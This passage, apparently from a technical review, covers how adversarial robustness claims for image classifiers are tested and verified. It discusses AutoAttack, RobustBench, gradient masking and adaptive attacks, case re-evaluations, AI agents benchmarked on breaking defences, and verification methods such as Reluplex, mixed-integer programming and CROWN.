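Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers, 43 with ℓ∞ defences and 6 with ℓ2 defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but the network by Qin and colleagues, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Some papers had used only part of the test set, which can explain small differences but hardly drops this large.

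For the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by a median of about 4 points, but a few much larger drops changed the ranking. Zhang and Xu (2020) had reported the highest robust accuracy in that group, 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, well below the 44.04% of the older network by Mądry and colleagues. Of all 49 networks tested, six fell to about 1% or less, although their papers had reported between 15.5% and 64.25%.

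Three CIFAR-10 networks show what each attack contributes. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
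| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point, so a tester could have used any of them. On the second, a tester who relied on cross-entropy would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy for a network that has no robustness. An attack that differs only in its loss and its use of targets reduces that accuracy to zero.

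The third network's outputs jump as the pixels change, which makes its gradients unreliable for finding adversarial images. FAB broke no images, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, broke the most. Even so, the other attacks broke 194 images that Square Attack had missed. No single attack would have been a safe choice for all three networks, and the tester usually doesn't know in advance which kind of network is being tested.

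Targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. Its robust accuracy was never more than 12 points above that of the best single attack, whereas cross-entropy's was once 89 points above. Square Attack's 17 networks included all nine trained on MNIST.

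Defences that add randomness need a modified test, because the same image can give a different gradient each time. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and had Square Attack average the loss over 20 passes. They left out FAB because it stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a slight random variation in the network is enough to restore the correct label. In all nine tests they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

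### RobustBench

RobustBench turned AutoAttack into a common examination. Its organisers, Croce and colleagues, run the attack themselves on networks that other groups submit, and publish the results in a leaderboard for each dataset and norm. They admit a network only if it meets three technical conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the pixels are not zero in general. Some defences round the pixel values first, which leaves gradient-based attacks with nothing to follow.
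- It always gives the same output for the same image. With a random classifier, even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
- It doesn't solve an optimisation problem each time it labels an image, since backpropagation through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

Developers must also describe the method in a public paper and give the organisers the network's weights, though they may ask for these to be kept private. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

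Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the technical conditions could discourage research on the defences they exclude. They argue that no standard test works reliably on such defences, so each would need an attack designed for it, and that a leaderboard mixing results from standard and custom attacks would be misleading. They add that most excluded defences make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

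Each entry shows the accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, the lowest accuracy under any attack so far. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since that suggests masked gradients. The network by Xiao and colleagues prompted this rule. Its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the organisers gave Square Attack 30 restarts.

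This protocol is still the usual reference. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones, calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. However, the newest networks listed in the documentation by Croce and colleagues date from 2024.

Recent papers also use AutoAttack as one part of a larger test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes replacing a network's final layer with one that makes a hard choice between classes, so the output can jump and the gradients are unreliable. Wang therefore combines AutoAttack with attacks on several substitute networks, including the original network without the new layer. The result may well be more trustworthy than one from AutoAttack alone on the same network, but it belongs in the column for additional attacks.

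### What shortcuts do to a result

A full run on a single Tesla V100 graphics processor took Croce and colleagues between 1.6 hours for a small ImageNet network and 15.1 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Testers can shorten the run by using fewer images, steps or attacks, but each of these changes affects the result differently.

Using fewer images adds sampling error, which can raise or lower the measured accuracy. At an accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point for 10,000 randomly chosen images, 1.4 for 5,000, 3 for 1,000 and 14 for 50. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, a network by Carmon and colleagues (2019) gets 52.00% on the first 50 test images with only two of the four attacks, and 59.53% in the full evaluation. A weaker attack cannot lower the accuracy on the same images, so the lower figure must come from the choice of images.

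For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a random sample of 5,000 images because the full validation set of 50,000 would take too long. Every network is tested on the same 5,000, so an unusually hard sample is hard for all of them. Results on different samples are less comparable. For example, the network by Engstrom and colleagues that scored 27.6% on Croce and Hein's 1,000 images appears to be the one that RobustBench lists at 29.22%.

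AutoAttack's random choices matter far less. When Croce and colleagues evaluated each of four networks with four random seeds, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.018 points.

Running fewer steps generally weakens the attack, by an amount that depends on the network. Auto-PGD also adjusts its checkpoints to the length of the run. A 20-step run has them at steps 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19 and 20, so it takes far fewer large exploratory steps than a 100-step run and differs from that run's first 20 steps. In Croce and Hein's tests, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but eventually reached higher values.

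Leaving out an attack can likewise only keep the measured accuracy the same or raise it. The 2020 results give an upper bound on the error from dropping FAB, because the remaining attacks together are at least as strong as the best of them alone. For 41 of the 49 networks, dropping FAB could have raised the result by at most 0.3 points. The bound is higher for the other eight, reaching 4.26 points for one of the networks by Wang and Zhang. Seven of those eight had published figures that were more than 20 points too high, so FAB tends to matter for the defences that most need a thorough test.

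Square Attack matters most on MNIST, where dropping it could have raised measured robust accuracy by as much as 5.57 points. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, the increase would have been more than 10 points.

Papers may use the name "AutoAttack" for different sets of attacks. The official software alone has several versions, which Croce and Hein describe in its documentation. The "standard" version is the one described here. "Plus" adds untargeted attacks with five restarts each, "rand" is for randomized classifiers and runs only the two untargeted forms of Auto-PGD, and "custom" lets the user choose the attacks. The standard version changed in August 2020, when targeted attacks replaced untargeted ones, so earlier results come from a different set of attacks.

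A shortened run is useful for finding mistakes or rejecting a defence early. If robust accuracy on the full test set is 5% after two of the four attacks, the other two can't raise it. A claim of higher robust accuracy than a network on the leaderboard requires the standard version, run on the same images with the same ε.

### A procedure for running it

1. Write down the dataset, norm, ε and test images before starting. Where RobustBench has a setting for the dataset, use that.
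2. Wrap the network so that it accepts pixel values from 0 to 1 and returns logits. If it needs the pixels on another scale, convert them inside the wrapper, or ε will mean something else. Don't apply the softmax, which would bring back the rounding problem.
3. Measure clean accuracy and compare it with the published figure. On ImageNet, different software versions can shift it by up to 0.16 points. A larger gap suggests an error in the wrapper or the image preparation.
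4. Try about 50 images. At a budget of 8/255, the software should report a largest change of about 0.03137, pixel values between 0 and 1, and no invalid numbers.
5. Run the standard version on the whole test set with a fixed random seed. Save the log and the altered images, then pass those images through the network again to confirm the count.
6. Look for warnings, and check how much Square Attack lowered the accuracy. If the drop exceeds 0.2 points, the result needs an attack designed for that particular network before anyone relies on it.

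AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so each result in the log depends on the attacks before it. In the 50-image example, the network labels 46 images correctly. The first attack breaks 19 of them and leaves 27, or 54% of the 50. The second breaks 1 of those 27, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%. The second attack may still be strong, since it wasn't run on the 19 images that the first had already broken. To compare the attacks, a tester has to run each on the full set, which the software offers as a separate option.

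People also often get the denominator of robust accuracy wrong. It is the total number of test images, so if a network labels 80% of them correctly and 60% of those are still labeled correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is at most 48%.

A complete report on the network by Carmon and colleagues could begin, "On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, clean accuracy is 89.69%. Robust accuracy is at most 59.53% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, measured with the standard version of AutoAttack and full access to the network." It should also give the software version, the random seed, any warnings, and the result of any stronger attack.

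## Checking whether an attack-based result can be trusted

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the figure alone doesn't show how loose the bound is. Past defences suggest that it is often very loose. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which researchers proposed defences and others broke them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) write that every defence supported only by attack results has been broken, apart from those based on adversarial training. A reviewer has good reason to doubt a new kind of defence until its developers have tried hard to break it.

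### How defences hide their gradients

The most common cause of an inflated result is gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

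The team found three forms of masking. One is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Suppose a linear classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4, so the gradient is zero. But an attack with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.031, can raise 0.43 to 0.461, which rounds to 0.5. If pixel values are evenly spread, the attack can push about 31% of them across a rounding threshold, changing each of those by 0.1. On average, the score can shift by as much as it could without the rounding, so the defence hides the gradient without adding robustness.

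Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network unchanged in the forward pass, but during backpropagation replaces the step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, the identity function is close enough, so the attacker treats the derivative as 1.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network, so each gradient calculation gives a different answer. Here the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages n gradients computed with fresh randomness:

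g ≈ (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n.

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 gradients raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, for instance to clean up an image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds, so a hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰ and a hundred factors of 2 give about 10³⁰. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the rounds by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over z and can leave the cleaning step out of the calculation.

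These are four of the defences that Athalye's team re-tested:

| Defence | Masking | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman and colleagues, 2018), CIFAR-10 | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations (Guo and colleagues, 2018), ImageNet | shattered, partly random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues, 2018), ImageNet | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
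| PixelDefend (Song and colleagues, 2018), CIFAR-10 | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman's team also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy, but the BPDA attack cut this to 30%, considerably lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The combined network was trained on images produced by a weak attack, so its training didn't include the images that a stronger attack finds.

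The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the closest image a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the network can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged and misclassify them, but the real one finds the closest image only approximately, which made the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the images.

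A reviewer needs evidence from the attack results themselves, because checking the design for rounding, randomness or loops can't rule out gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe masking in fully differentiable networks with none of these components. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking also comes in degrees and proposes several ways to measure it.

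### Warning signs in the results

Most of the following signs come from the list by Athalye's team. Each is a result that a well-functioning attack should not produce.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM breaks more images than PGD | PGD searches the same set with many more steps |
| A black-box attack breaks more images than a white-box one | a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more |
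| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | the attacker may replace the image with any other picture |
| Accuracy doesn't fall as ε grows | the larger set contains the whole smaller set |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed | following a useful gradient should beat guessing |
| The gradient is exactly zero | PGD never leaves its starting image |

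The unlimited-budget test takes little compute and requires no knowledge of the defence. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can change any image into any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that can return more than one label. A budget of 0.5 is nearly as decisive, because the attacker can turn every test image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, can't exceed 10%.

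*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, reports an iterative attack that failed this test. The attack used cross-entropy loss and had an unlimited budget, but it left one network with 16% accuracy. On another network, FGSM reduced accuracy to zero while none of the iterative attacks did, which is a second warning sign.

AutoAttack's software automatically checks for some of these problems. Besides the warning about Square Attack, it warns the user if the network gives different outputs for the same image, if the outputs look like probabilities instead of logits, if the loss has a zero gradient at some images, or if the network seems to run an optimisation while classifying. A run without warnings is only weak evidence that the result can be trusted, because the checks cover only known problems.

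### Why a fixed set of attacks can fail

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some form of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and broke all thirteen using only known techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

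One of the thirteen was the design by Xiao and colleagues (2020), whose network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the pixels can alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient at an image is informative only very close to that image. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged 20,000 gradients per step, each from a randomly perturbed copy of the image. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% that Xiao's team had claimed for the version tested. The attack needs two million gradients per image, which would be far too much computation for a standard test of every network.

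Other defences must be tested using an attack with a different objective. Roth and colleagues (2019) built a detector that rejects an image if its logits change too much when noise is added, and claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, so the classifier labels its images with unusually high confidence. A minimum-norm attack stops next to the decision boundary, where a little noise restores the correct label. The detector catches both kinds of image, and running either attack for longer would not help, because neither is designed to produce images that pass the detector's test.

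Tramèr's team instead took an ordinary image x′ from another class and searched for an allowed image z with nearly the same logits, by minimising

‖s(z) − s(x′)‖₂²,

where s is the list of logits. The classifier mislabelled every resulting image, and the detector caught 17% of them. When the team also averaged this objective over the detector's noise, it caught none. They had seen no clear warning signs in the original results, so passing the checks in the table above would not have been enough.

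They also found that a randomized classifier by Li and colleagues (2019) mislabelled unmodified test images 5–10% of the time because its scores varied so much between runs. An attacker could submit the same image until the label came out wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one wrong label in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Anyone claiming robustness for a randomized classifier therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

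Tramèr's team concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They read each defence's paper and code, worked out which component stopped existing attacks, and aimed the simplest possible attack at that component. They added complexity only when that failed.

### A full case: "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", claiming robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds noise and other random changes. Small classifiers attached to several layers of the network then each produce their own logits. A rule called CrossMax combines them in three steps:

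1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining value across the layers.
3. For each class, return the third-highest value across the layers.

The defence had more evidence behind it than most. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was high but plausible. The developers had also run attacks from a blank image towards a class such as "cat", with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and the resulting images had recognisable features of the target class. Earlier researchers had seen this in networks that really were robust, and it suggested that the defence's gradients were informative.

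Zhang and colleagues first tested the evaluation itself. They replaced the network's last layer and retrained it so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack code found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak. They also plotted the loss around an image and found it full of sharp spikes. Holding the randomness fixed made the plot much smoother, as did averaging the loss over many runs.

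They then trained networks with the developers' released code and strengthened the attack in stages. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + averaged gradients (EOT) | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
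| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. CrossMax sorts the values, so a change in the pixels can abruptly switch which layer determines a class's final score, and the gradient changes with it. Zhang's team made a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead, attacked the copy, and tested the resulting images on the full defence. The copy was unusually similar to the full defence because the two had the same weights and differed only in how they combined the logits.

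In a test on 32 images, the adapted Auto-PGD had to average many gradients per step over the defence's randomness to work well, but averaging more than 100 brought no consistent improvement. The team also attacked images that the network had mislabelled before any perturbation, because a randomised classifier may label the same image correctly on the next run.

The re-measured figures come from only 100 test images, so an accuracy of 11% has a sampling margin of about 6 points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point drop. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported better results for larger networks with adversarial training, but the code for those was not public, so developers could still argue about them.

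The first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final changes were up to ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the mistake, and the figures above are from the corrected version. Zhang's team now recommends saving the attacked images to disk and checking them with a separate script whose only other inputs are the original images, the budget and the defended network.

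Robustness results for diffusion-based purification have needed the same kind of correction. This defense uses a generative model to add noise to an image and then remove it before classification. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature, reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the defense's apparent robustness collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the defense's randomness enough times.

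### A 2026 claim under the same checks

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. They report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against the version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers, with 20 gradients per step. The best earlier result they list for a randomized defence under this protocol is 71.29%.

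Some of the checks are reassuring. Square Attack leaves accuracy at 81.81%, so it is weaker than the white-box attack, PGD, as it should be. PGD also gets stronger with more steps, lowering accuracy from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100. But images made by attacking a separate ResNet-50 network lower accuracy to 70.59%, about 5.5 points below the 100-step PGD result. This is the second warning sign in the table, because an attack with no access to the defended network should not be stronger than a white-box one.

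Habibi and colleagues report this and acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. The claim for the network they tested should be at most 70.59%, which already removes its lead over the earlier result. The case of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" suggests averaging 100 gradients per step, building a copy of the network with fixed starting states or simpler dynamics, attacking that copy, and testing the resulting images on the real network.

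### Criticism of AutoAttack as a standard

AutoAttack is fixed and public, so developers can run it after every change to a defence and keep the version that scores best. The final score then partly reflects that selection, even if nobody meant to game the test. Athalye's team compared a final adaptive attack to a held-out test set, because the attacker designs the attack only after the defence is complete. Some other attacks are also stronger than AutoAttack on particular networks. Talluri cites one by Guo and colleagues that beat it on 16 of 20 defences.

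Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test that every new defence should pass, in addition to adaptive attacks. They never presented it as the strongest possible attack. On that reading, the results above are much more of a problem for papers that test only with AutoAttack than for AutoAttack itself.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to benchmarks that use one ε per norm, because the ranking of two networks can change with ε. They also object that benchmarks cover only some norms and that AutoAttack gives no indication of how much a better attack would change the result. Their final objection, that users cannot choose how much computation to spend, is overstated, since AutoAttack also has a stronger version and a customisable one.

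The choice of norm has the most striking effect on the result. A CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes has 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but 9.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. The size of the budget, ε, also matters. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking, but for ℓ∞ they found only one pair of networks whose order reversed above the standard budget.

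Their alternative uses minimum-norm attacks, so that one run gives the whole accuracy curve. For each norm, they ran a pool of these attacks on 17 networks and recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. These distances define an "attack frontier", the lowest accuracy curve that the pool can produce. An algorithm then builds a combination of attacks that needs fewer queries (forward or backward passes through the network) than the full pool. At each step, it either adds a new attack or runs a chosen one for longer, picking the option that moves the curve furthest toward the frontier per extra query. The algorithm produced combinations limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

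Scionis's team tested these on 13 other networks, with 1,000 images each. At the standard ε, the largest combination compares with AutoAttack as follows:

| Norm | Networks on which it matches or beats AutoAttack | Mean accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new method was clearly better for ℓ2, while AutoAttack was slightly better for ℓ∞, the most common setting. AutoAttack also needed fewer queries, at most about 7,000 per image on these networks. Over whole curves, the new method did better for all three norms, but its designers optimised it for that measure. The new method also covers ℓ0, the number of values changed, which AutoAttack does not.

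The new method is a weaker choice than AutoAttack for a reviewer worried about gradient masking. Its pool contains only white-box attacks that use gradients, and Scionis's team acknowledge that it doesn't faithfully test defences that hide gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A curve over many perturbation budgets is useful for comparing networks once other tests have made masking unlikely.

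### Letting AI agents design the attack

An AI agent could in principle follow the procedure that Tramèr's team used by hand, reading a defence's code and writing an attack for it instead of running a fixed set of attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a benchmark called AutoAdvExBench. Talluri reports that the best agent broke about three quarters of the defences that had been rewritten as tidy exercises, but only about one in eight defences in their original research code. A stronger language model broke about half of the exercises and a fifth of the real defences.

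Talluri attributes the gap to the many libraries, software versions and dependencies in real code. If so, getting old research software to run is a bigger part of the difficulty than devising the attack. Coding agents have improved rapidly since these tests, so current ones would probably succeed more often. Even a modest success rate is useful to a reviewer, because one working attack is enough to refute a robustness claim. An agent's failure to find an attack is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

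## Proving the robustness of a given network

A failed attack leaves open whether an adversarial example exists. A verifier is a program that tries to settle the question by reasoning about all the allowed images at once. For an ℓ∞ budget these images form a box, since each pixel value has its own fixed range. For each wrong class j, the margin at an image z is

f_j(z) = logit of the correct class − logit of class j.

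The network is robust at x if the minimum of every margin over the box is above zero. A verifier can prove this by finding a lower bound above zero for each minimum, without computing the minimum exactly. When an attack uses the logit difference, each image it tries gives an upper bound on the same minimum.

Bounding the difference between two logits works much better than bounding each logit separately. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network whose two logits are a + 1 and a + 2, where a ranges from 0 to 3 over the allowed inputs. The logits range from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 5. Because these ranges overlap, the separate bounds can't rule out a change of label, even though the second logit is always 1 larger than the first and the label never changes.

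A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe input set safe, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, so speed and precision matter as well.

A small example is enough to compare the main methods. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to two pixels as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Let s = x₁ + x₂, and suppose the margin is

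f = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) + 0.4.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), is the most common nonlinear part of an image classifier. The margin is 0.4 when s is at most 0, rises to 1.4 as s goes from 0 to 1, and stays there. Its true minimum is therefore 0.4, which is positive, so the network is robust. A reader can see this from the formula, but in a network with thousands of units, a verifier has to work it out mechanically.

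### Why ReLU units make the problem hard

If each unit is fixed as on (positive input) or off, the network is a linear function. Finding its minimum over a box is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with many variables. But each unit can be on for some allowed images and off for others. With n such units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

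Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample of this kind is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also solve many other problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle, which is a list of conditions that must all hold, into a network. For example, the condition "p or not q or r", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), becomes the unit ReLU(q − p − r), which returns 1 if the condition fails (q = 1 and p = r = 0) and 0 otherwise. The network has one such unit per condition, so an input for which they all return 0 solves the puzzle.

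The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, which an attacker could exploit. Two more units per variable prevent this by computing ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1). The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between them, so the specification can require it to be zero.

One of the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition for verifiers, consists of 100 puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, that Edoardo Manino encoded this way. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all 100. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier to verify.

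One reason is that many units are stable, meaning they are always on or always off within the box, so they need no separate cases. In the example, halving the budget keeps s between −1 and 1, so s − 1 is never positive and the second unit is always off. The margin is then ReLU(s) + 0.4, which can't fall below 0.4.

### Exact answers: Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Katz and colleagues also built Reluplex, a verifier that delays case distinctions as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts variables until every linear constraint holds. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables. It first satisfies the linear constraints, allowing these variables to violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one unit at a time.

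Reluplex searches the small network for a counterexample by looking for values that satisfy a − b + 0.4 ≤ 0, where a and b are the outputs of the first and second units. It could start from s = 0, a = 0 and b = 0.4, ignoring the ReLU rule. But the second unit's input is then −1, so b should be 0. One repair raises that input to 0.4, which makes s = 1.4. Now b is correct, but a should be 1.4, and correcting it raises the margin to 1.4. The search can keep alternating between repairs like these without reaching an answer.

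After a set number of repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, with the unit either off or on. If the first unit is off, s is at most 0, so the second unit is off too and the margin is 0.4. If the first unit is on, a = s, and a counterexample needs b ≥ s + 0.4. This is impossible because the second unit's output, b, is either 0 or s − 1. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property holds.

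Splitting only when repairs failed took much less work than listing every combination, but Reluplex was still slow. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

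Mixed-integer programming hands the cases to general-purpose optimisation software instead. Suppose a unit's input t lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The formulation adds a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and replaces a = ReLU(t) by four linear constraints:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ t
- a ≤ u · z
- a ≤ t − l(1 − z)

With z = 0, the first and third constraints force a to be 0, and t can't be positive. With z = 1, the second and fourth force a to equal t. The software then minimises the margin over the pixels and all the z variables. The small network has four combinations. The minimum margin is 0.4 with both units off, 0.4 with only the first on, and 1.4 with both on. Having only the second on is impossible, since s can't be both at most 0 and at least 1.

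Solvers avoid trying every combination by first letting z take fractional values, which gives a quick lower bound on the margin. That bound depends on l and u. If the interval between them is much wider than the unit's real range, the fractional problem allows many outputs that the network can't produce, and the solver has to split into cases far more often. Even an exact method therefore needs tight bounds on every unit.

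### Interval bounds

The cheapest bounds come from passing a range of values through the network instead of a single image. If a layer computes t = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b and each xᵢ lies within rᵢ of its midpoint mᵢ, then t lies within

|w₁|r₁ + … + |w_d|r_d

of w₁m₁ + … + w_dm_d + b. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). Repeating this layer by layer takes about as long as classifying two images. Developers also use interval bounds during training, to make networks easier to verify.

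In the example, s ranges from −2 to 2 and s − 1 from −3 to 1. The first unit therefore returns between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so

f ≥ 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6.

This is a correct lower bound, but it doesn't prove the property. It combines the first unit's smallest output, which needs s ≤ 0, with the second unit's largest, which needs s = 2. Interval bounds don't account for both units depending on the same pixels. In a deep network, every layer adds more of these impossible combinations, and the ranges usually become far too wide unless training kept them narrow.

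### Linear relaxation and the choice of slope

CROWN keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels. For a unit whose input t lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, it replaces the ReLU by two straight lines:

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

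CROWN starts at the margin and works backwards through the network. To get a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each unit with the unit's lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the pixels. If that function has weights w, its minimum is its value at x minus ε‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ budget, or minus ε‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget. Replacing the whole network with one linear function is crude in the middle of the range, but the resulting bound is always valid.

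In the example, the first unit has a positive coefficient, so CROWN uses ReLU(s) ≥ αs. The second has a negative one, with l = −3 and u = 1, so CROWN uses ReLU(s − 1) ≤ (s + 2)/4. Together they give

f ≥ αs − (s + 2)/4 + 0.4 = (α − ¼)s − 0.1.

Since s ranges from −2 to 2, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −0.1 − 2|α − ¼|. A slope of 1 gives −1.6, which is worse than the interval bound, and a slope of 0 gives −0.6. The best slope is ¼, which cancels the terms in s and gives a bound of −0.1.

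The α in α-CROWN stands for these slopes. The verifier adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound, much as PGD changes pixels to raise the loss. It can stop at any time, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. In a real network, it also adjusts the slopes used to bound the units in earlier layers, and Kaulen and colleagues describe adjusting these jointly with the slopes for the final bound.

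No slope gives a lower bound on the margin above −0.1, because at s = 0 the relaxation allows the first unit to return 0 and the second to return 0.5, which makes the margin −0.1. The real second unit returns 0 there, since its input is −1. The mixed-integer problem also gives −0.1 if its integer variables may take fractional values, because it then allows the same impossible outputs.

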